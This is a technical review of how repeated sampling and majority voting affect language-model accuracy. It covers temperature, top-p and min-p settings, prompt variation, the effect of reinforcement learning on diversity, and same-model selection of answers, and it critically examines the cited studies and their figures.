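Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, asked GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions and found that the accuracy of a vote often rose over the first few runs and then fell as more were added. On one claim from a set of 500 to fact-check, the model gave the correct verdict in 67% of runs, so extra runs made the vote more reliable. On another, it gave the correct verdict in 34% of runs and the same wrong verdict in 56%, so a large enough vote was always wrong.

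Accuracy can rise before it falls because the easy questions settle faster. Suppose that every question has two possible answers, and that a run is right with probability 0.85 on 60% of the questions and 0.4 on the rest. The vote scores 0.67 with one run, 0.71 with five and 0.61 with 101. Five runs are enough to remove most of the slips on the easy questions, while the damage on the hard ones takes longer to build up. If a share $\alpha$ of the questions is easy, with success rate $p_1$, and the rest have success rate $p_2$, accuracy in a case like this peaks at about

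$$K^* = 2\,\frac{\ln\left[\dfrac{\alpha\,(2p_1-1)}{(1-\alpha)(1-2p_2)}\right]}{\ln\left[\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}\right]}$$

runs, which is 5.2 in the example. Real question sets have more than two levels of difficulty. For the fact-checking claims, Chen, Davis and colleagues instead fitted a curve to the accuracy at six numbers of runs between 2 and 100, and it predicted the accuracy at other numbers well.

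Voting can also raise average accuracy while making a right answer less likely on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 runs from two small models on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice set of graduate-level science. Voting raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9% and that of Llama-3-8B from 27.3% to 31.3%. Yet it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, counting drops of any size. The averages still rose because voting can lower that chance only slightly on a question that a single run seldom gets right. The largest drop on any question was 47 percentage points, and the largest gain was 70.

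To decide which questions to vote on, Bahuguna accepted the leading answer if at least three quarters of the first eight runs agreed, and otherwise voted with 64 runs. This saved runs but did not change accuracy. On the questions where Llama's runs agreed most, the leading answer was right only 28.6% of the time, less often than on the questions where they agreed least.

### How much voting adds for reasoning models

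Unlike most leading models today, those two small models were not trained to reason at length before answering. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how such reasoning affects voting. The Qwen3 models suit this test because users can turn their reasoning on or off without changing the model. The table gives results for eight runs on the 500 competition problems of MATH-500, with two other models for comparison.

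| Model | Reasoning | One run (%) | Vote of 8 (%) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | off | 84.4 | 89.4 | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 94.8 | 96.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 85.4 | 89.8 | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 95.8 | 97.0 | 29% |
| Gemma-3-27B | none | 90.2 | 92.0 | 18% |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | on | 96.4 | 97.0 | 17% |

With reasoning on, voting adds about one point instead of four or five, but it removes about the same share of the remaining errors. The gains are therefore small mostly because the test is easy. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, voting added an average of 9.2 points for the four reasoning models in the study and 4.7 for the four without reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, it added 5.3 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others.

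Reasoning also improved accuracy more than voting did. A single run of Qwen3-8B with reasoning scored 94.8% on MATH-500, while a vote of eight runs without reasoning scored 89.4% and used nearly twice as many tokens.

Reasoning can both hurt and help a vote. When a model usually gets a question wrong, the right answer can win the vote only if the wrong answers are scattered, and reasoning makes them more likely to match. On MATH-500, two wrong answers to the same question from Qwen3-8B matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off. Reasoning raised the match rate for both model sizes on all five benchmarks, and the difference persisted when Althoubi compared only questions that the model often got wrong in both modes. But reasoning also reduced the average share of questions on which fewer than half the runs were right, from 37% to 14%.

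There is less evidence on larger commercial models. Loo (2025) found in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on MATH-500 with one run, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. On HotpotQA, where questions need facts from several documents, 20 runs raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score by 0.4 points, or one more right answer out of 250. In both cases a second model picked the most consistent answer, so neither result comes from a plain vote count. The results mainly show that extra runs add little when a model is already nearly always right.

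Voting also did little for agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a vote of three runs raised accuracy by at most two points for the four models tested. According to the paper, an early wrong action commits an agent to a wrong path, and different runs make the same early mistake. Agreement was more useful for deciding when to answer. If the agent answered only when all three runs agreed, accuracy rose by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but roughly four questions in ten went unanswered. GPT-5 was right 90.2% of the time when five runs agreed, which happened on 48% of the questions. A review tool could similarly send cases to a person when the runs disagree.

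### Accuracy and faithful reasoning

A vote can return the right answer even if the written reasoning is not *faithful*, meaning that it does not reflect the process that produced the answer. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tested whether accuracy and faithfulness rise together, using four commercial and open models on 100 GSM8K problems.

The faithfulness test compared each reasoned run's answer with the answer the same model gave without reasoning. A run counted as faithful if the answers differed, because the reasoning had changed the result, and as unfaithful if they matched, because the model could have reached that answer anyway.

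| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 runs (%) | Share of runs counted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78, 90, 86 | 0.54, 0.51, 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78, 74.3, 74.3 | 0.27, 0.89, 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98, 99, 98 | 0.44, 0.48, 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81, 86, 83 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.22 |

Accuracy and faithfulness did not rise together. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose 12 points with five runs, while its faithfulness score barely changed. That was the only statistically significant change in accuracy (p = 0.031), and with eight comparisons, the probability of at least one significant result by chance is about one in three.

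Claude's runs are independent, so the number of runs can't affect the result of any one of them. The average score per run should therefore be about the same with one run as with five, apart from chance variation, and a jump from 0.27 to 0.89 is far too large for chance. Mehta reads the figures as a sign of "overthinking", in which several attempts lead the model to doubt answers it had right, but something else probably changed between the conditions, such as the way the software read the answers.

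The accuracy figures are another reason to treat the study as weak evidence about any of these models. Llama-3-70B, a model from 2024, gets 93% of GSM8K questions right in a single run, so 78% is surprisingly low for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The experiment capped responses at 1,024 tokens and took the last number in the text when it found no clearly marked answer, which could have caused some right answers to be marked wrong. A score of 74.3% is also impossible on exactly 100 questions.

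### Improving on the plain count

Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to runs in which the model seems confident, based on signals such as token probabilities and response length. Across eight models and five benchmarks, none of the 280 combinations beat the plain vote by more than chance would explain. The weighted and plain votes returned the same answer 98.5% of the time.

Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, had more success by comparing the answers with one another. They drew 99 runs per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on PopQA, a set of factual questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure. A small ranking program, trained on other questions with known answers, then scored each distinct answer by five features:

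- its number of votes relative to the leading answer
- its length
- how close its meaning is to the average of all the answers
- whether every step of the reasoning behind it stays on the subject
- how many intermediate steps its runs have in common

The ranker was more accurate with 18 runs than a plain vote was with 99. When both used 99 runs, the ranker's accuracy was 6.8% higher in relative terms. Both methods got roughly a third of the questions right, so the gain was only about two percentage points.

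One question asks who wrote the novel *Intensity*. Stephen King got 47 votes and Dean Koontz, the correct answer, got 42. King's name was also closer in meaning to the average of all the answers, so neither feature would have corrected the vote. Another run answered "Steven King", which an exact comparison counts as a separate answer. Part of the ranker's advantage may come from free-text answers like these, where a plain count splits votes between spellings. That would fit its smaller savings on mathematics and the failure of weighted votes in Althoubi's study, where every answer was a number or a letter.

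The ranker's accuracy also depends on its training questions. On MATH-500, it averaged 59.8% across all numbers of runs when the training questions came from the same source and 52.4% when they came from PopQA.

Any method that departs from the vote will correct some answers and spoil others. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) proposes counting the two separately, as *rescues* and *regressions*. In its experiments on competition mathematics, one method overrode the vote with answers from executed programs. Settings with similar gains in accuracy differed in how many right answers they spoiled. A user who already relies on the vote may care more about that number than about the net gain.

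### Free text and numbers

Voting is also possible on free-text answers if software first groups them by meaning. Latent self-consistency, a method from Oh and Lee's *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2026), does this using a list of numbers that represents the meaning of each response.

To get that list, the software adds six special tokens to the end of a finished response and reads off the model's internal activity at those positions. Oh and Lee trained the special tokens on responses with known final answers, so that two responses with the same answer get similar lists and two with different answers get dissimilar ones. If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between responses $i$ and $j$, on a scale from −1 to 1, each of the $N$ responses gets the score

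$$w_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \exp\left(\frac{S_{ij}}{0.5}\right)$$

and the software returns the response with the highest score. The exponential makes close matches count for much more than distant ones, so the winner tends to come from the largest group of similar responses. Strictly speaking this is selection, but it follows the same principle as a vote.

On six sets of short-answer questions, with ten runs each, it did about as well as an exact count:

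| Model | One run (%) | Plurality vote (%) | Latent self-consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.3 | 72.2 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0 | 77.1 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.4 | 82.7 | 82.6 |

The method is mainly useful for longer answers, where an exact count is impossible. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it raised the share of truthful free-text answers from 39.9% to 43.5% for the 8B Llama model and from 48.0% to 48.8% for the 70B model. For the 8B model, it picked a response from the largest group, and so the most common answer, 93% of the time, compared with 74% for a random pick. The gain in truthfulness is small because the most common answer is often the misconception. The modal ceiling therefore applies to groups of answers as well as to single ones.

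Similarity of meaning is also a looser test than equality. In the code-review example, "the loop skips the last entry" and "the loop skips the first entry" differ by one word. Grouping them together would count a false claim as support for a true one.

For numerical estimates, the software can take the mean or the median instead of counting. Suppose that a model's estimates of some quantity scatter around a typical value with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that this typical value is off by $b$. The expected squared error of the mean of $n$ runs is then

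$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With $b = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$, the typical error (the square root of this quantity) is 2.2 for one run and 1.3 for five. It never falls below 1, because more runs reduce the scatter but not the bias.

A single extreme value has little effect on the median. If five runs estimate that a repair will take 10, 11, 12, 13 and 120 hours, the mean is about 33 and the median is 12. Neither the mean nor the median can safely replace a vote when the answer must be an exact number. For example, the answers 18, 18, 26, 14 and 9 have a mean of 17, which no run gave.

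### Answer keys and open-ended judgement

Grading against a fixed answer key can still produce errors. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite have tests that sometimes pass and sometimes fail the same code. In a set of programming contests, 35 of the 122 problems they checked had tests that rejected at least one solution listed as correct.

Another weakness of multiple-choice questions is that runs can agree by chance or through a shared bias. Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of GPQA Diamond right with four options to choose from. Althoubi calculates that if the model either knows an answer or guesses at random, 53% of its right answers were guesses. Althoubi also cites an experiment by Kaihua Ding in which shuffling the options cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%, which suggests that the runs had agreed partly because they favored the same position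 in the list.

Written reviews have no list of options, so two runs are less likely to make the same false claim by chance than to pick the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In Althoubi's data, wrong answers matched much less often on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, than on questions with four or ten options. This suggests that agreement between reviews is stronger evidence of correctness than agreement on a multiple-choice answer. Runs can still agree on a false claim if their errors have a shared cause, such as a missing file.

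Each question in these experiments has one accepted answer, while a reviewer has to decide which problems are worth raising, how serious they are and when to stop looking. Competent reviewers can disagree on all three, and a vote picks the most common opinion, which may not be correct.

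## Temperature, top-p and other ways to vary the samples

A vote can correct a mistake only if some of the runs avoid it, so repeated sampling needs runs that differ. Raising the temperature makes them differ more, but past a point it also makes each run worse. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured both effects in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*. The table shows the coverage they found for Mistral 7B Instruct, a small model, on 359 LiveCodeBench programming problems that it can solve at least occasionally.

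| Temperature | 1 run (%) | 16 runs (%) | 512 runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.8 | 26.6 | 37.3 |
| 0.3 | 18.6 | 38.0 | 66.0 |
| 0.5 | 18.1 | 43.8 | 79.5 |
| 0.8 | 16.4 | 47.5 | 87.9 |
| 1.0 | 14.3 | 46.6 | 89.1 |
| 1.5 | 5.2 | 27.3 | 65.9 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 4.4 |

A single run does best at a temperature of 0.3. Raising the temperature to 1.0 lowers a single run's success rate by about four percentage points but raises the coverage of 512 runs by 23 points. At 0.1, most extra runs repeat the same attempt, so 512 runs have only twice the coverage of one. At 2.0, nearly every program fails.

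### Temperature for a vote and for best-of-n

Coverage requires only one correct run, but a vote succeeds only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model answers a hard question correctly in 1% of runs at a low temperature and 5% at a higher one, the higher temperature raises coverage over 64 runs from 47% to 96%. The vote still returns a wrong answer if that answer is much more common at both temperatures. On an easier question, where the right answer leads a wrong one by 45% to 35%, a higher temperature can shrink the lead, so that more runs are needed for a reliable vote.

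When the whole answer is a single token, such as "accept" or "reject", temperature can't change which answer wins a large vote, because dividing all the logits by the same number leaves their order unchanged. If "accept" has a probability of 0.60 at temperature 1, it has 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.55 at 2. Written reasoning before the verdict removes this guarantee. The probability of a verdict is then a sum over many possible lines of reasoning, and temperature changes the weight of each. (A later section reports a temperature sweep for models used as graders.)

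Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, compared temperatures for voting and for best-of-n. They tested voting on 200 competition problems from MATH and best-of-n on 100 short programming exercises from MBPP, with 13 models on each task. Best-of-n used unit tests as a perfect scorer, so its result equals coverage. The table shows how much accuracy was lost on average by using each fixed temperature instead of each model's best one, with 128 runs per problem.

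| Temperature | Loss with voting, MATH (%) | Loss with best-of-n, MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.6 | 22.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 10.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 | 7.2 | 4.2 |

Voting did best at temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7, and best-of-n at 0.7 to 0.9. Part of that difference could come from the tasks, since voting was tested on mathematics and best-of-n on programming. But within MATH, Du and colleagues still estimated that the best temperature for best-of-n was about 0.1 higher than for voting. A real scorer makes mistakes, and a higher temperature gives it more wrong answers to overrate, so best-of-n with a reward model may work best at a lower temperature than these figures suggest.

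The best temperature for a vote also rose with the number of runs, though it changed little beyond 32 runs. General-purpose models usually did best at temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7, while models trained further on the task could use 0.9 to 1.1.

Du and colleagues also proposed a way to choose the temperature without an answer key. It uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

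$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

As the temperature rises, the average entropy of the generated text increases slowly at first and then sharply. Researchers attribute the sharp rise to cascading errors, in which one unsuitable token makes further unsuitable tokens more likely. When they held the text fixed to the greedy answer and raised only the temperature, entropy stayed low, so flatter probabilities alone don't explain the rise.

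The TURN method picks the temperature at which the logarithm of the entropy curve turns from concave to convex, just before the jump, and adds 0.1 for best-of-n. It lost an average of 0.3% on MATH and 0.5% on MBPP, compared with 0.8% and 0.9% for the best fixed temperatures. In a test with one Llama model, 40 sampled texts were enough for a good estimate. Because TURN relies on entropy, a project that reviews code could use it without grading any reviews, although the experiments covered only short answers and programs.

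Within the usual range, sampling temperature often has little effect on a vote's accuracy. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares votes at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0 for a model that fills in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. The higher temperature raised accuracy from 77.1% to 78.3% on GSM8K and lowered it from 40.1% to 39.5% on MATH.

More varied runs also don't help if they all miss the same things. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) had a model look for errors in 100 data tables, a task close to reviewing. Five runs at temperature 0.7 flagged noticeably different sets of cells, but on 62 tables a vote on the cells scored lower than the average single run. The vote helped no more on the tables where the runs differed most than on the others. The runs at 0.7 also missed the errors that the model missed at temperature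 0.

### One temperature or several

Because the best temperature differs from question to question, *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proposed spreading the runs evenly over many temperatures. Orly and colleagues tested how much this mixing can help, using four models (Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B) and three benchmarks: LiveCodeBench, MATH-500, and Hi-ToM, a multiple-choice set about what characters in a story believe about each other's beliefs. They typically drew 1,500 runs per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from 0.075 to 4.2.

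For nearly every question, the success rate had a single peak as the temperature varied. If the greedy answer is right, the success rate starts at 1 and falls as the temperature rises. If the greedy answer is wrong, it starts at 0, climbs to a peak and then falls. This finding is partly an assumption, because the researchers fitted each question's measurements with a smooth curve that could have only one peak. They report that the measurements rarely departed from this pattern and that most departures could be noise.

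The best single temperature usually rose with the number of runs, and it varied a good deal between tasks.

| Model | LiveCodeBench: best for 1, 16 and 256 runs | MATH-500: best for 1, 16 and 256 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.8, 1.0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.3, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1, 1.2, 1.1 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 |

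Some of these differences have little effect on accuracy. For a single run of Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench, the best temperature was 0.1, at which the model solved 58.5% of problems, but it solved 57.3% at a temperature of 1.0.

On Hi-ToM, the best temperatures were much higher, up to 3.0 for Qwen3-8B. Lucky guesses could explain some of this. The researchers kept only questions that a model seldom got right, and each question has 15 options, so 16 random guesses would include the right answer 67% of the time. Sixteen runs of Mistral at its best temperature included it only 46.5% of the time. On such a test, a high temperature can raise coverage just by spreading a model's guesses more evenly across the options, without improving its reasoning, and this would not make a vote more accurate.

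To find the best mix of temperatures, let $P_{ij}$ be the success rate on question $i$ at temperature $j$, and $K_j$ the number of runs at that temperature. The average chance that every run fails is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{j}\left(1-P_{ij}\right)^{K_j}$$

Orly and colleagues searched for the numbers $K_j$ that make this smallest for a given total. The best mix of temperatures beat any one fixed temperature by about 10% at some numbers of runs. For example, Mistral's best temperature for 16 runs on LiveCodeBench is 0.8, but a single run at 0.8 solves 12% fewer problems than one at 0.3. The advantage nearly vanished when the mix was compared with the best single temperature for each number of runs. For Mistral and GPT-OSS on LiveCodeBench, it never exceeded about 0.1 percentage points. Spreading the runs evenly across temperatures did worse than a tuned single temperature in most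 cases, though it may suit people who can't tune.

Splitting the runs across temperatures adds little because each temperature gets fewer runs. Suppose two questions each have a success rate of 10% at their own best temperature, zero at the other's, and 7% at a compromise in between. With 20 runs at the compromise temperature, each question has a 77% chance of at least one success. With 10 runs at each of the two best temperatures, the chance is 65%. When success rates are low, splitting is better only if the rate at the best temperature is more than twice the rate at the compromise. If the compromise rate were 4%, for example, 20 runs there would have a 56% chance of at least one success, so splitting would be better. The threshold is lower when each question's best temperature also has some success on the other question. It is about 1.65 if success rates follow a bell-shaped curve across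 temperatures.

The number of runs also determines which questions matter when choosing a temperature. With 16 runs, the model will almost certainly solve a question at least once if it gets it right half the time, but has less than a 1% chance if it gets it right once in 2,000 runs. Moderate changes in temperature hardly affect either chance, so they change coverage mostly through questions that take around 16 runs to solve. Those questions tend to share a range of good temperatures.

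For the same reason, a rough choice of temperature is usually good enough. Orly and colleagues split each benchmark into parts by labels such as subject and difficulty, then compared the temperature chosen on the whole benchmark with the best one for each part. The chosen temperature did at least 10% worse than the best one in only 15 of 2,688 cases, all of which used four runs or fewer.

These results concern coverage, so they don't show whether mixing temperatures would help a vote. The models are also small, and on MATH-500 and Hi-ToM the Qwen models ran without their reasoning mode.

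### Top-p and min-p

High temperatures harm samples mainly by raising the combined probability of very improbable tokens. Suppose that four sensible tokens have a combined probability of 99% at temperature 1, in the proportions of the earlier example (0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10), and that 50,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 1% equally. At temperature 2, the unsuitable tokens have a combined probability of 92%, because each becomes slightly more probable and there are so many of them.

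Top-p doesn't prevent this if the software applies temperature first. At temperature 1, a top-p of 0.9 keeps exactly the four sensible tokens. At temperature 2, those four have a combined probability of only 8%, so top-p also keeps about 45,000 unsuitable tokens to reach 90%.

Min-p sampling uses a different cut. It keeps a token only if its probability is at least a fraction $m$ of the most likely token's:

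$$p_i \ge m \cdot \max_j p_j$$

With $m = 0.1$, min-p keeps only the four sensible tokens at both temperatures. At temperature $T$, it removes any token whose probability at temperature 1 is less than $m^T$ times that of the most likely token. For $m = 0.1$, this threshold is a tenth at temperature 1 and a hundredth at temperature 2.

*Top-H Decoding* (2025) reports that accuracy with top-p nearly collapsed at temperature 2 on GSM8K and GPQA, while min-p lost less. The drop for one small model, Phi-3-Mini, was 74%. *p-less Sampling* (2025) found that most methods that exclude unlikely tokens also performed worse at high temperatures on a small reasoning model.

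These results don't show that min-p gives better answers, since users can choose a lower temperature instead. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), which introduced min-p, claimed that it beat existing methods in both quality and diversity. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence and disagreed. They tested plain sampling, top-k (which keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens), top-p and min-p on GSM8K. They used nine models in two versions each, 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, and up to six values of each method's own setting.

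Min-p did not outperform the other methods when each got the same number of attempts at finding good settings. A rerun with a different prompt format gave min-p higher scores for two of 12 models. Schaeffer and colleagues also reanalysed the human ratings behind the original claim, and only one of 12 comparisons favoured min-p after correction for multiple tests. In a second human study, min-p did better mainly at high temperatures, where every method scored lower than at temperature 1.

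That comparison covers single answers, and min-p may be more useful when the aim is coverage. Orly and colleagues tried it on Hi-ToM with two of their models. For Mistral at temperature 2, the best min-p setting gave 53.2% coverage with 16 runs, compared with 46.5% for the best temperature without min-p. With 1,024 runs, there was no detectable difference. Both 16-run figures are below the 67% that random guessing would reach, so the test needs to be repeated on questions that are harder to guess.

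There is much less evidence on how top-p affects aggregation. *Enhancing reasoning accuracy in large language models during inference time* (2026) took votes at only one combination of settings, top-p 0.9 and temperature 0.8. *Control the Temperature* (2025) compared top-p values of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and found the best balance of quality and diversity at 0.7. However, it measured diversity by how many different word sequences the correct answers contained, which is weak evidence about the accuracy of a vote.

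The definition implies a risk to coverage, because top-p can remove an unlikely token altogether, while a low temperature only makes it rarer. If every correct review has to begin with a token that top-p removes, no number of runs will produce a correct review.

### Why temperature 0 still gives different outputs

The rounding described earlier makes outputs vary even at temperature 0. For example, if every result is rounded to three digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each step rounds to 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

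The order in which a graphics chip adds numbers depends on the batch size, and this order affects the rounding. Many people have blamed the variation on this rounding together with the chip's thousands of simultaneous calculations, whose order might depend on which finishes first. Thinking Machines showed that this explanation is incomplete by multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip and getting exactly the same result every time.

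*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the *seed*, the number that determines the random draws, makes the draws repeatable but doesn't remove the small differences in the probabilities themselves. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI offers a seed setting but warns that identical requests may still produce slightly different outputs.

The differences matter most where no token is nearly certain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across several chips, batch sizes and models, and found negligible variation in probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant variation in those between 0.2 and 0.8. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that earlier studies of temperature 0 found differences in final answers and generated code as well as wording.

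This variation is a poor substitute for sampling because it depends on other users' traffic and the outputs can share long stretches of text, as the answers about Feynman did.

### Models that fix these settings

Users of several leading commercial models can't tune temperature. According to AWS's model card *Claude Fable 5.1*, requests to that Anthropic model on Amazon's cloud service must omit temperature or set it to 1.0, and must omit top-p or set it to 0.99. A request can't specify both temperature and top-p, and the model doesn't support top-k. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists nearly the same limits for an earlier version.

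OpenAI's developer documentation page *Create chat completion* warns that support for settings differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models. Kimi also limits kimi-k2.6 to one answer per request, so a user who wants five answers has to send five requests.

These users can still change how long the model reasons. Claude Fable 5.1 has five effort levels, from low to max. In the forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a user's summary of OpenAI's documentation lists levels from none to xhigh for later GPT-5 models. Running some samples at lower effort would add variety but would probably make those runs weaker. Users can also change the prompt between runs, as Bugbot did when it shuffled the parts of a code change. People who run open models on their own machines still control all the settings.

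### Varying the prompt

Splitting the runs between two prompts can correct a vote that more runs of either prompt would not, because the prompts may lead the model to favour different wrong answers. Suppose that one prompt gives the right answer in 35% of runs and wrong answer X in 45%, while another gives the right answer in 35% and wrong answer Y in 45%. A large vote with either prompt alone returns a wrong answer. With half the runs from each, the right answer wins with 35% of the votes, against 22.5% each for X and Y. If both prompts favour X, the combined vote still returns X.

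Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried this in AIMO 3, a competition in which programs have five hours to solve 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The entry ran the open model gpt-oss-120b eight times per problem at temperature 1, let it write and run code, and took a vote weighted by the model's confidence. Some runs used the standard instructions, while others used instructions to start with small cases, work backwards, or classify the problem first.

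| Instructions for the eight runs | Problems solved (of 50) |
|---|---|
| Standard for all eight | 39.3 (average of 21 attempts) |
| Five standard, one of each other strategy | 40 |
| Three standard, five others | 40 |
| Two of each strategy | 38 |
| Small cases for all eight | 37 |
| Working backwards for all eight | 39 |
| Classifying for all eight | 36 |

Nitarach's conclusion that more diversity meant worse performance is firmer than the figures support. Repeated attempts with the standard instructions ranged from 34 to 42, with a standard deviation of 1.7, and each of the other rows is a single attempt. Another strategy, writing code first, scored 41 on its first attempt and then 38 and 34. The experiment found no gain from mixing strategies, but it could easily have missed a gain of one problem. The temperature test could just as easily have missed a gain that small, since it compared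 single attempts, which scored 38 at 0.5, 40 at 0.8 and 37 at 1.2 with min-p.

Nitarach's explanation is that sampling at temperature 1 already removes any correlation between errors, leaving nothing for different prompts to do. The evidence is an estimate of the correlation that came out negative on all 19 problems where it could be computed. But the formula can't give any other result. If $v$ of $N$ runs are right and $\hat p = v/N$, then

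$$\frac{\dfrac{v(v-1)}{N(N-1)}-\hat p^{\,2}}{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)} = -\frac{1}{N-1}$$

for every $v$ between 1 and $N-1$. With eight runs, the estimate is always −0.143, whatever the model does. A simpler explanation is that the other strategies were weaker on their own, and that the prompts may have shared their favourite wrong answers.

The competition's hosts measured the same model's coverage on the private set at about 45.5 of 50 problems with 20 runs. The best attempt with a vote solved 42, so better selection could have improved the result somewhat, even with the same prompt.

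*Stable LLM Ensemble* (Niimi, 2025) varied the solved example in the prompt instead of the strategy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct predicted the star rating, from one to five, of each of 1,000 restaurant reviews. It rated each review five times, with a different example in the prompt each time, and the median was the final prediction. In one condition, Niimi picked the examples at random. In the other, a program sorted 18,000 reviews into five groups by meaning and used the most typical review from each group as an example.

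| Examples | Temperature | Average single prompt (%) | Median of five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.8 | 70.7 | 73.5 |
| Random | 1.5 | 66.2 | 71.8 |
| Typical of each group | 0.8 | 70.7 | 71.4 |
| Typical of each group | 1.5 | 61.0 | 76.2 |

In the last row, the higher temperature lowered the average score of the five prompts but raised the score of their median answer. One prompt fell to 27.5%, but one bad prompt need not change the median. The best single prompt scored 75.6%, almost as much as the median, although a user wouldn't know in advance which prompt that was. Niimi didn't test the same example in all five prompts, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of using different examples from the benefit of taking a median. The gain appeared with only one of the two sets of examples.

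Software can also vary the start of the answer. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) made two small models begin their reasoning with different first tokens, chosen from the eight most likely. With 8 to 32 runs, this gave higher coverage than raising the temperature to 1.3 or 1.6, and it largely preserved the accuracy of a single run. A different first token can lead the model to another line of reasoning without adding randomness to every later step.

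### Whether reinforcement learning narrows the range of answers

The same paper argues that further training often makes a model nearly always start with the same approach to a problem, even though it still has others. This could matter for most reasoning models, because developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training makes answers that pass an automatic check more likely.

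*What Broke & Why* (2026) compared Qwen3-14B before and after such training. Single-run accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points and coverage with 4 to 16 runs rose by about 4.8 points, but coverage with 64 runs fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Yue and colleagues in which the original model also overtook the trained one once the number of runs was large enough.

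*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) measured diversity directly, comparing the correct answers among eight runs of a small Qwen2.5 model before and after a common form of reinforcement learning. Diversity fell here too, by all three measures on all six mathematics benchmarks. On GSM8K, one measure fell from 0.59 to 0.38.

In the Qwen3-14B experiment, the trained model is still the better choice with five or ten runs, since the loss appeared only with many more runs. The original model doesn't always catch up. In *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026), where a program checks every step of a formal proof, the original model proved no theorems at any number of runs.

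The training also doesn't always make written text more uniform. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) used reinforcement learning on open-ended writing, with rewards based on good reference answers, and then drew five responses per prompt at temperature 1. The overlap in wording between responses rose only slightly, from 23.7 before the training to 24.0 after it on a standard scale. Five code reviews could differ that much in wording and still report the same bugs, so projects that merge reviews would need to measure how much the findings differ.

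## When the same model selects among its own outputs

A plurality vote can't choose between whole reviews, and on questions with short answers it returns the most common answer even when a rarer one is right. A judge that reads the candidates might do better in both cases, and the easiest judge to set up is the model that wrote them. In the code-review example, the project would give the five reviews to the same model and ask which one to send to the programmer. In several experiments, a same-model selector did no better than a vote, and often did worse. Results improve when the model checks each candidate many times, or when developers train a judge for the task.

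### How a model chooses among its own answers

In pointwise scoring, the model rates each candidate in a separate call, and the software returns the highest-rated one. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) asked the model to judge the reasoning and the final answer, then give a score from 0 (certainly wrong) to 10 (certainly correct). Because each call includes only one candidate, two reviews that contradict each other can both get a 9.

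In a tournament, the model compares candidates two at a time. Comparing every pair among twelve candidates takes 66 calls. A knockout takes only 11, but one bad comparison can eliminate the best candidate.

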